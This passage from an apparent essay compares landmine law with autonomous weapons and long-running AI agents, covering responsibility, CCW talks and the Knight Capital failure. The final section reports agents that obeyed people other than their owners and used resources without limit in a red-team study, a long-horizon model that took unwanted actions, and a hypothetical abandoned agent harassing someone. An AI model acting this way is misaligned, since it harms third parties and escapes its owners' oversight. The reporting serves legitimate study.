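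Strasbourg Observers' *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (2017) criticised the ruling for ignoring how children behave, and noted that a 13-year-old was badly hurt in the same minefield in 2006. The criticism is persuasive. Although Erol was three years younger and his minefield had no comparable watch post, in both cases the army knew that children grazed sheep beside mines and its wire didn't keep them out. The majority was right that no state can prevent every accident, but that doesn't show that a watch post overlooking only part of the field was enough, especially as the army's own investigators wanted to move the post.

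Victims can sometimes win compensation without identifying who laid the mine, but it may take years. Bianet's *ECHR Punishes Turkey for Unclaimed Mine Explosion* describes two Turkish women who brought claims in June 2000, one of them for her children. Turkish courts awarded the equivalent of about 22,000 and 38,000 euros, but the money did not arrive until 2011 and 2012. The European Court of Human Rights also hears complaints only against parties to the European Convention, and Russia stopped being one in September 2022. It is unclear whether the court could hear a complaint about a mine that Russian soldiers laid before then but that killed someone afterwards, partly because lawyers disagree about when an attack with a mine takes place.

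### Four grounds and one bus

The table applies the four grounds to the bus. It assumes that the army kept its map but never sent it to the government that now controls the road.

| Who | Laid the mine | Controls the road | Knows of the mine | Can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army that withdrew | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the government lets it in |
| The government, before anyone reports the mine | No | Yes | No | Not without a search |
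| The government, after a report | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The retired engineer | Yes, under orders | No | Yes | No |

Once someone reports the mine, the passengers' strongest claim under the Corfu and Albekov reasoning is against a government that had no part in laying it. International law has repeatedly placed duties on whoever currently has the power to act. Amended Protocol II imposes a duty to clear mines, Corfu a duty to warn of them, and Albekov a duty to protect people from them. The English act of 1827 similarly held new landowners responsible if they knowingly left spring guns in place.

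The approach makes sense for preventing the next explosion, because the government can close the road immediately and the retired engineer can't. It is less fair as a way to share the cost, because an invaded country may have to pay to clear the invader's mines, as Egypt complains. A rule could separate the two by requiring the government to clear the road and the army that laid the mine to reimburse it. The duty to give technical and material help is a modest step in that direction. The army also still owes the government its map, which would probably have helped the passengers more than money.

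Another drawback of making duties depend on knowledge is that a government may prefer not to know. If it surveys its roads and finds mines, it has to act, but if it never looks, it can plead ignorance. The judges in Corfu partly dealt with this by inferring knowledge from a close watch on the strait, though that gives a state no reason to keep watch. Albekov is more useful here because once Russia knew there were mines in the area, its failure to locate them exactly counted against it. A report of one mine on the depot road should therefore oblige the government to search the rest of the road.

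### Why it is hard to convict a soldier

A state can be responsible for harm that nobody intended, but a war-crimes conviction requires a guilty mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, normally requires both intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

The problem for a prosecutor is that the engineer was not practically certain his mine would harm civilians. His not knowing who the victims would be doesn't matter in itself, because a man who leaves a bomb in a crowded market doesn't know who will die either, but is practically certain that someone will. On the invented figures used earlier, the road had about a 93 per cent chance of reopening to civilians within five years. If there was also an even chance that a deminer or a tank would reach the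 mine before a bus did, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would be about 46 per cent. Accepting that risk may be appalling, but a 46 per cent chance is far from practical certainty.

An army that lays many thousands of such mines can be practically certain that some will kill civilians. That still may not make any particular commander guilty, because the law of war allows some expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

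Many legal systems also punish people who knowingly take risks. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) distinguishes two forms. A person acts with dolus eventualis, a concept mainly from continental Europe, when they foresee a possible harm and are indifferent to it. Recklessness, its nearest equivalent in common-law countries, is a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave. Both fit a commander who leaves the mine armed, expects the villagers to return and doesn't care whether it harms them.

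Whether recklessness or dolus eventualis (foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it) is enough to convict depends on the court. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Marta Bo, an Italian specialist in international criminal law, compares Additional Protocol I with the Rome Statute. Lawyers have read the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I as including recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness, and opinions differ on whether it also excludes dolus eventualis. Neither treaty makes an attack a separate war crime just because it fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Courts have instead treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, which is awkward because a commander who doesn't care whom he hits is not aiming at civilians.

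Bo argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that accepting dolus eventualis or recklessness would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly risks killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But she concluded that even these lower standards would usually not be met, because working with such systems changes what people perceive and understand about the risk. This problem hardly arises with a mine, because the engineer knows that anything heavy enough will set it off. The lower standards would therefore make more difference for mines than for the AI-supported weapons Bo discusses.

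Article 14 of Amended Protocol II requires states to punish people who breach the protocol and "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians". If "wilfully" has the same meaning there as in Additional Protocol I, a national court could already convict a reckless minelayer whom the International Criminal Court would have to acquit. But the prosecutor would first have to show that laying the mine broke the protocol, which permits persistent anti-vehicle mines.

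### Guilt for doing nothing

A prosecutor might have a stronger case over the decision to leave the mine behind. In an example from Bo (2022) that is close to the one used here, an autonomous weapon programmed to attack a tank hits a bus, and its operator fails to stop it. Many national laws treat such a failure as equivalent to an act if the accused had a duty to prevent the harm. It is uncertain whether the Rome Statute does the same, because its drafters deleted a general provision on omissions.

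The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), a summary of a later article by Bo, gives two conditions for this kind of guilt: a legal duty to act and the capacity to do so. The commander who withdraws in the third month may meet both. He is responsible for precautions, he knows the checkpoint is about to close, and he may still have engineers who can lift the mine. Over the five years, the capacity to remove the mine disappears as knowledge of the danger grows. The retired engineer who sees buses on television knows far more about the actual danger than the commander did, but he can't do anything about the mine.

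An army could exploit the second condition by choosing weapons that nobody can stop. If guilt requires the capacity to intervene, an officer who fails to use an off switch is easier to convict than one whose mine never had one. Bo responds by proposing a new treaty duty to keep human control over autonomous weapons, so that somebody can stop them. An army would then have to justify its decision to use a weapon without an off switch.

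In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, Bo (2025) disputes that war must always produce mistakes for which nobody answers. The law on mines partly supports her. States could make reckless minelaying an international crime, or require all mines to have an off switch, without any advance in technology. They have chosen not to, perhaps because their own soldiers would risk prosecution.

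### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have a different worry, that nobody may be to blame for what a machine does. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias in 2004 and its application to weapons to Robert Sparrow in 2007. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates Matthias's argument. A manufacturer normally answers for a defective product. But if a machine behaves in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, the manufacturer did not have enough control over it to be fairly blamed. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

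Sparrow considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. The programmers could not predict what a learning system would decide, and may have warned the army about that. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

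By Matthias's reasoning, the mine leaves no responsibility gap, because its fuze did exactly what the manufacturer promised and the engineer expected. Yet perhaps nobody is guilty of killing the passengers. The engineer laid the mine lawfully against tanks, his commander had no time to remove it, and the new government never heard of it. Each of them lacked either knowledge of the road or the means to act on that knowledge. So a long delay can produce much the same result as an unpredictable machine, and using a simpler, better-understood weapon would not prevent it.

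Michael Robillard, a philosopher and former US Army officer, replied to Sparrow in 2018 that the gap is an illusion. He argued that unless a machine is a real moral agent, in which case it can answer for itself, its choices are only the earlier choices of the people who built and used it. The apparent gap is just the difficulty of identifying those people. His argument is convincing for a mine, because people chose its weight threshold, decided against a timer and picked the road. But the Corfu judges had sworn witnesses and naval experts, and they still couldn't establish who had laid 22 mines less than three years before. When nobody can identify the people responsible, the victims are not much better off than if nobody were responsible.

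In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich challenged another step in the argument, the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that they can have such control by virtue of being in command. This is true of the commander who ordered the mine laid and the one who left it armed. Without their orders the mine would not have exploded, and both could foresee the kind of harm it might do. His argument is less useful for later officials, because they inherit the danger without having commanded anything.

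*Meaningful human command* (2023) lists what moral responsibility usually requires: free choice, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act on one's intentions. The engineer had all three on day one but at most the knowledge in year five. It proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the instructions patients write for a time when they can't decide for themselves. A commander would set out beforehand what a weapon may do in circumstances he won't be there to judge, and accept responsibility for those actions.

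A good minefield plan would be something like this, with a date for removal and a named office in charge. But the medical comparison is weak in one important respect, because a patient's directive mainly affects the patient, who has the right to take risks with his own life, while the engineer's would affect passengers who never agreed to it. Writing the directive down makes it much easier to establish who accepted the risk, but it gives the engineer no more right to impose that risk on the passengers.

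An engineer who mines a road doesn't know who will use it later, but he knows what the mine will do to anyone who does, and he can record this on a map. If pedestrians are too light to set off the mine, a government that receives the map can reopen the road to them the same day. If a weapon's behaviour had changed unpredictably since it was deployed, the record would be unreliable. The government now in charge of the road would lack the knowledge to act safely. It would have to assume that the weapon might attack anyone, and investigators might be unable to explain an attack afterwards.

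### Paying without proof of fault

Civil law has long made people pay for accidents even when nobody committed a crime. In *War torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) applied this idea to war. She argued that autonomous weapons would inevitably commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In her view, nobody could be criminally liable for these violations, and nobody should be, because criminal punishment is for moral wrongs. She argued that states should pay for them instead. She compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured so many people that courts developed modern accident law.

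The 2016 proposal still required a violation of the law, so it might not help the passengers if a court found that the engineer laid the mine lawfully. In a second article with the same main title, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war, however many civilians it affects. She proposes an international system under which states would pay for civilian harm whether or not the act was lawful. The families on the bus would no longer have to show what the engineer knew, or argue about whether the attack took place on day one or in year five.

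Under liability without fault, claimants would not have to prove a guilty mind, but they would still have to prove where the mine came from. Britain could not prove this in the Corfu Channel case. Many armies use the same models, and a state may no longer exist by the time its mines go off. A common fund could pay victims without settling these questions, but if every state contributed equally, the fund would give none of them a reason to lay fewer mines.

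Liability is also meant to deter harm, but delay weakens the deterrent. Suppose 1,000 persistent mines will kill ten civilians, and each death costs the state 35,000 euros, as in Albekov. That comes to 350 euros per mine, many times the price of a simple pressure mine, so adding a timer would seem cheap by comparison. But if the deaths come 20 years later, a finance ministry that discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year would count only about 132 euros per mine. The minister who approves the mines will probably have left office by then, and a government that expects to lose the war may not count the cost at all.

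A deposit would partly correct for this. A state could pay 350 euros into a fund for each mine it lays and get the money back when it proves it has removed the mine. It would then face the cost when it decides to lay the mines, and it would have a reason to keep accurate maps. A government under attack is unlikely to pay on time, so its allies might have to pay the deposit when they supply the mines.

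## What do mines teach about AI weapons that wait for a target?

Most rules for mines rely on someone knowing where a weapon is and what will set it off. That is harder to know for a weapon that flies, recognises vehicles by sight or sound, and runs on software that its owner can replace. From 2024 to 2026, governments in the CCW discussed limits on such weapons, and many of those limits resemble the ones in mine law.

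### Weapons that already wait

CAPTOR, a sea mine the US Navy introduced in 1979, was among the weapons that wait longest for a target. It was a capsule moored in deep water with a torpedo inside. It listened for passing vessels, ignored those that sounded like surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a submarine. The torpedo then searched for the submarine by itself. The Navy has been developing a successor called Hammerhead, with a newer torpedo.

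The Hornet, an American munition from the 1990s, uses sound and ground vibration to pick out vehicles up to about 100 metres away, then launches a small warhead that searches for the target from above. Russia's POM-3, an anti-personnel mine that appeared in Ukraine in 2022, senses footsteps through the ground. In the air, the Israeli Harpy could originally search about two and a half hours for radars, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018).

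Both sides in Ukraine also land small drones beside supply roads and leave them with the rotors off until a vehicle comes. Many trail a fibre-optic cable, so hills and jamming don't interrupt the video. The drones can wait much longer than they can fly. If flying takes 600 watts and the camera and link take 10, the energy for ten minutes of flight will run them for ten hours.

| Weapon | How long it can lie in wait | Last human decision |
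|---|---|---|
| Harpy | A few hours | At launch |
| Ambush drone with a pilot | Hours, sometimes longer | Shortly before the strike |
| POM-3 | Reportedly 8 or 24 hours | When soldiers scatter it |
| Hornet | 4 hours to 30 days, depending on the timer | When soldiers arm it, if they then leave |
| CAPTOR | Reportedly several months | When the crew lays it, if nobody returns for it |

An ambush drone may lie beside the road all day, but it usually strikes less than a minute after the last human decision. A pilot watches the road and decides when to attack, much as a soldier does with a command-detonated mine. Some drones can lock on to a vehicle the pilot has marked and fly the last stretch on their own. The ICRC does not consider this enough to make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has already chosen the target.

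If software chose the vehicle too, the last human decision would come earlier, when the pilot stopped watching. Soldiers make that change to a Claymore by adding a tripwire, but they could make it to a drone by installing an update that nobody could detect by looking at the drone.

### How these weapons differ from mines

An army can map a buried mine and fence it off because the mine stays where it was put. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres may strike anywhere in that area, so its user has to judge a much larger area, and fencing off the launch site would not protect the people in it. Movement therefore weakens control, although a drone that finds no target can fly home or crash somewhere safe, while a mine can stay in the ground for years.

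A weapon that chooses among several objects also weakens its user's control. A pressure mine explodes under the first heavy vehicle, but a drone may find three vehicles and attack the one that best fits its target profile. Its user has to judge in advance whether the civilian harm would be excessive, without knowing which vehicle it will hit or who will be nearby. The ICRC allows users to judge some strikes together, for example when several drones attack the radars of one air-defence system. But the combined attack must have a defined end, so a commander could not count every strike over an indefinite period as one attack.

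Software can strengthen or weaken control, depending on who changes it. An army could shorten the active time of a thousand drones with one message, which it cannot do with a thousand buried mines. But a mistake or an intruder could also change all the drones at once. The most serious case is a weapon that keeps learning after it is activated. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because nobody could foresee well enough what they would attack. It also holds that an army must repeat its legal review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets.

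Being able to recall a weapon strengthens control, provided that the link works and somebody has the job of using it. The ICRC also infers from the rule of precautions that if an army could feasibly have used a weapon that let a person step in and spare civilians, it may have been obliged to do so. In its view, the army cannot excuse itself by saying that the autonomous weapon acted too fast. This partly answers the worry that armies could escape blame by choosing weapons that nobody can stop.

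Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who proposed war torts, doubts that comparisons with older things can settle such questions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), she argues that calling these systems weapons understates how independently they may act, while comparing them to soldiers, child soldiers or military animals overstates it. All these comparisons also suggest a single physical entity. Sari's article for EJIL: Talk! describes a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, another part confirms it and a third attacks it. These roles change with circumstances, so nobody could list in advance the parts that will make up the weapon.

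Crootof concludes that states need new law because they cannot simply extend the old rules to AI weapons. She is right that states cannot simply copy mine law, which offers almost no guidance on learning systems or changing networks. But the comparison with mines holds for delay, because a commander's information goes out of date just as fast whether a spring or a neural network sets the weapon off.

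### Do better sensors spare civilians?

The United States argued in a 2018 CCW working paper that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Its examples included munitions that destroy or disable themselves and systems that identify and hit military targets more accurately. The argument is clearly right when the comparison is with a pressure mine. The CAPTOR sea mine could ignore surface ships, so it would have spared most of the civilian vessels that a contact mine endangers.

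A sensor helps more when the target is easy to distinguish from civilian objects. In the ICRC's example, a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of one type of submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. A weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well hit the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians.

The chance of a mistaken attack also grows the longer a weapon waits. Suppose a roadside weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in 10,000 for a tank, and 200 lorries pass each day. If the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one lorry is about 2 per cent on the first day and about 45 per cent over 30 days (1 minus 0.9999 to the power of 6,000). The sensor is still a great improvement on a pressure mine, which would probably have blown up the first lorry, but it would not make a wait of several months safe.

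Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A sensor that has correctly ignored the same lorry every morning will probably ignore it tomorrow, but a new model of lorry or an unusual load may cause an error every time. Tests need to include such conditions. The CCW's December 2025 draft called for "realistic simulations" of how armies would use these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegation asked on 2 September 2026 to put the word "realistic" back. The M85 bomblet did well on flat Norwegian gravel and badly in Lebanon, which shows why tests need to be realistic.

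Even a perfect sensor can't detect whether a war has ended. A submarine is still a warship in peacetime, so a CAPTOR mine that identified one correctly the day after a ceasefire would still attack it, and the attack would be unlawful. Only a signal to disarm the mine, a timer that shut it off, or a person who came back to disarm it could prevent that.

### Limits on time and place

In May 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules that would limit how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. Two years later the CCW's expert group took up part of this idea, concluding that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

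The group then had to decide whether a person who sets such limits beforehand has enough control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. Once a minelayer has left, he can control the mine only through limits he set beforehand.

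The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS accepted indirect control but, in paragraph 7 of its third part (Box III), listed measures to support it. The table compares these measures with the ICRC's proposals from the same month and with existing limits on mines.

| Limit | Mine law | ICRC proposal | CCW draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 days for scattered anti-personnel mines, with a backup by day 120 | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure |
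| Place | Fence and guards around persistent anti-personnel mines | Limited area with no civilians present | Limited area and a "defined perimeter" |
| Number of strikes | No limit on the number of mines | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure |
| How it ends | Self-destruction and self-deactivation for scattered anti-personnel mines | A person can switch it off, or if that isn't feasible, it destroys or neutralizes itself | An off switch, a built-in mechanism, or both |
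| Targets | No mines designed for people to set off, under the Mine Ban Treaty | No people, and only objects that are military by nature | "Military objects" |

The draft is weaker than it looks in the table. It says states "should" take these measures, so it would not oblige them to. The fence in Amended Protocol II has to keep civilians out, but the draft only requires the weapon to operate inside a defined area, which may be full of people. The ICRC would allow these weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

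The rule on ending an operation lets an army choose between an off switch and a timer. A weapon with a 30-day timer and no radio could comply, even though nobody could stop it on day 10 if the villagers came home. The ICRC would accept a timer without an off switch only where supervision and intervention are not feasible, and it would then also want a backup that disables the weapon. It says such a mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

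Neither text gives a number of hours, and no government seems to have proposed one. A single number would be hard to defend because the risk to civilians varies by place. Suppose a commander may accept at most a 5 per cent chance that civilians have arrived since he last checked. He could wait about five weeks on the depot road, where the invented chance is 1 per cent a week, but only one hour on a city street where the chance is 5 per cent an hour.

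If a rule set an acceptable risk to civilians instead of a time limit, each army would make its own estimate of how soon civilians might arrive. The 1980 rules on scattered mines had the same weakness until states set a 30-day limit for anti-personnel mines in 1996. The limit is crude, because 30 days may be far too long near a town, but an outsider can test whether a mine meets it. States could set different limits for different weapons and surroundings, perhaps long ones for the deep sea and very short ones for places where people live.

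### What the experts agreed in September 2026

By the time the expert group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, the text had lost two important parts. The measures on human judgement and control are in paragraph 36.

The limit on targets was the first to be removed. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that a July draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, but a civilian vehicle becomes a military objective only through how it is used. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. It proposed restoring the restriction in paragraph 36.

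This restriction would protect the bus on the depot road better than a more accurate sensor would. It would also have a drawback for armies, because soldiers often travel in ordinary lorries and pickups, and an autonomous weapon would have to let those vehicles pass unless a person chose the target.

The other part concerned weapons that armies could never use lawfully. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them, except for a small number for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the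 deletion, and Brazil expected later talks to take up the issue.

The explanation is reasonable for a text that had to win consensus in two days. But the loss matters, because much of the mine ban's success came from destroying stockpiles, and rules that cover only use leave stockpiles in place.

Delegates also disagreed about what paragraph 36 requires. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that sub-paragraph (d) permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection may raise many more difficulties than navigation. A drone that waits beside a road and fires at anyone who comes close would act much like an anti-handling device, and it could not easily tell a soldier from a curious child.

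Turkey added that the report's references to human control create no legal standard beyond existing law. On that reading, paragraph 36 would have little force of its own. Turkey also said that the references do not require constant direct control over a weapon, which is sensible, since few governments ask for a person to steer every missile.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, criticized the loss of wording on human control and protection after three years of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was more positive, concluding that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

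### A ban on weapons that people set off

In its most ambitious proposal, the ICRC asked states in August to prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That wording comes from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", such as a drone that looks for a uniform or a face.

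The clause covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so it would also apply to a weapon designed to attack vehicles if soldiers used it against people on foot. Unlike the mine treaty, it does not exempt anti-handling devices. A weapon that targets tanks would stay lawful even though it kills the crew, because the tank sets it off.

A person's legal protection can change within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one lifting it to fire may look alike to a sensor. Protection can also depend on a person's reasons, which no target profile contains. In another ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base stays protected if he is stealing for himself, but can lose that protection during the theft if he is doing it to help the enemy.

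The August paper adds that police forces might adopt such weapons and armed groups might acquire or modify them. The history of improvised mines is good reason to worry about armed groups.

The ICRC also says its proposal fits current practice, because armies use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. This is true of most autonomous guns and drones, but the ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, and anti-personnel mines, which target people, are deployed in Ukraine and Myanmar today. If the proposed ban covered mines, it would also forbid anti-personnel mines to countries that have refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States and Russia, which would give them another reason to oppose it.

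An anti-personnel weapon with a camera that can recognise a rifle may harm fewer civilians than a mine or an artillery barrage in an evacuated area with trenches, where nearly everyone is a soldier. But it would still have to recognise when a soldier is surrendering or unconscious, and a weapon that attacked many wounded soldiers could violate the rule against leaving no survivors. Having a remote operator check the picture before each shot would keep much of the military benefit, but it would require more soldiers and a link that an enemy might jam.

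### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports both plans and a 29 October vote in which 163 countries supported a UN resolution on the subject.

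On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. It adopted neither plan as a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and it put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Jurist reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a "significant step forward".

The main positions were far apart:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.
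- Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections.
- Turkey had said in September that the experts' work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one.
- Austria wanted a binding protocol and had called the experts' text a minimum basis for going further.
- The ICRC, which has no vote, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin at once and said it regretted the outcome.

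All these governments could agree on the word "instrument" without giving up their positions. Turkey can support an instrument if it is a voluntary framework, and Austria can support it if it becomes a protocol. They will have to decide what form it takes in 2028, and the consensus rule will still let any one of them block the decision.

Many states support a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 CCW members. By the middle of the conference, the campaign had listed 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes them more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

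CCW members agreed on binding limits for anti-personnel mines in 1996 but not for anti-vehicle mines a decade later, so either outcome seems possible for autonomous weapons. These weapons look more like anti-vehicle mines, because several of the largest armies expect to rely on them.

### The mine ban as a model

In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urge willing states to stop waiting for consensus. They recommend moving the talks either to an independent process like the one that produced the Mine Ban Treaty or to the UN General Assembly. In either forum, states could decide by vote, set deadlines and include survivors and campaigners. They argue that a strong treaty would influence even governments that did not join, by stigmatizing the weapons and putting pressure on manufacturers.

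The mine ban supports this argument, because several countries that never joined it stopped making anti-personnel mines. But some members left when they felt threatened, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and China would leave out some of the armies best able to build them.

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, the researcher who imagined a switchable successor to the PARM mine, question the campaign's strategy rather than its aim. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compare the campaign with those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Campaigners against landmines could show people a mine and the injuries it caused. Autonomy is harder to show because it is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and a photograph often can't prove that software, rather than a person, chose the victim.

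Rosert and Sauer also see a risk in relying mainly on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. That claim becomes weaker if sensors improve, whereas a mine's pressure plate will never be able to distinguish a child from a soldier. They would put more weight on the objection that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. They would also have a treaty require human control over certain functions instead of banning a category of weapon.

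The diagnosis is mostly convincing, and Spider's override supports it, because the override was hard to detect from the outside. An inspector who counts drones in a warehouse likewise learns little about what their software will do next month.

A duty to keep human control is easier to interpret away than a prohibition, though. The experts' report already refers to human judgement and control, but Turkey accepted it on the understanding that those words add nothing to existing law. The ICRC's clause on weapons that people set off combines some advantages of both approaches, because it defines the banned weapon by its function and still makes clear what a soldier may not do.

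Verification would still be weaker than for mines. Investigators could examine a captured drone's software, or require armies to record who approved each strike, but they would usually learn of a violation only after the weapon had attacked someone. A limit built into the hardware would be easier to check in advance. If a drone's only battery lasts six hours, an inspector can confirm that it will not still be waiting for a target next week, whatever its software does.

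## What limits suit AI agents that keep running outside war?

On 1 August 2012, trading software that nobody had used for nine years cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software was ordinary code with no AI in it, and it had stayed on the firm's computers like a forgotten mine in a road. AI agents pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one, and they could cause similar trouble if their owners forget about them.

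The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The old code, called Power Peg, belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once an order was complete. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the change, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

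In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

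The SEC doesn't mention mines, but the case resembles what happened on the depot road. In both cases, someone left a dangerous device in place after its purpose had ended, the surroundings changed, and people who had never heard of it set it off by doing something normal. The last human decision about Power Peg probably came in 2005, when the firm moved the counter and left the rest, so the code sat there for about seven years before it was set off. Knight did decide to delete the code in 2012, but nobody deleted it from the eighth server.

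Unlike the army that had withdrawn, Knight still owned the dangerous device and could have disconnected it. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares then went into an account with a $2 million limit. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they passed the limit within a second. But the limit did not block any orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

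Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Another trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond a preset amount of capital, and Knight's staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). A legal duty to have a limit is therefore weak protection until somebody tests whether the limit stops the machine.

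### How long agents run alone

It is hard to say how many AI agents are running today with nobody watching. The best-known measure of their endurance, the "time horizon" published by the research group METR, is the length of task a model can finish, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long an agent runs, since an agent may do a day of human work in an hour, and one that does a small job every morning may run for years. A more relevant figure would be how long agents keep their access to accounts, money and data after someone last checked on them, but developers seem to publish little about that.

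OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that longer runs bring new problems. It describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole run. Like the Norwegian trial of the M85 bomblet, the earlier tests had given little information about the conditions that mattered.

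In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had e-mail and chat accounts and a memory that lasted between sessions. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some used computing resources without limit. Because the researchers were provoking failures, the results don't show how often agents fail in normal use, but an agent that stays online for a year will probably meet someone who tries to break it.

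Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries about agents whose owners have lost interest. In a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja 2024), he pointed out that somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance and then abandon the agent. In one of his examples, a person with a grudge gives an agent $500 to pose as many different people and harass somebody wherever they appear online. The harassment might continue after the owner had forgotten the grudge. Zittrain was making a forecast and gave no actual case of an abandoned AI agent.

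An abandoned agent can also go out of date quickly, because its surroundings include other people's software. Zittrain recalls two Amazon sellers of the same second-hand book. One appeared to set its price 1 per cent below the other's, while the other added about 30 per cent to the first one's price. If both sellers updated their prices once a day at those rates, a $20 book would pass $2 million in less than seven weeks. Each rule made sense on its own. A person checking the price weekly would have noticed the problem by the second week.

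### Timers and leases

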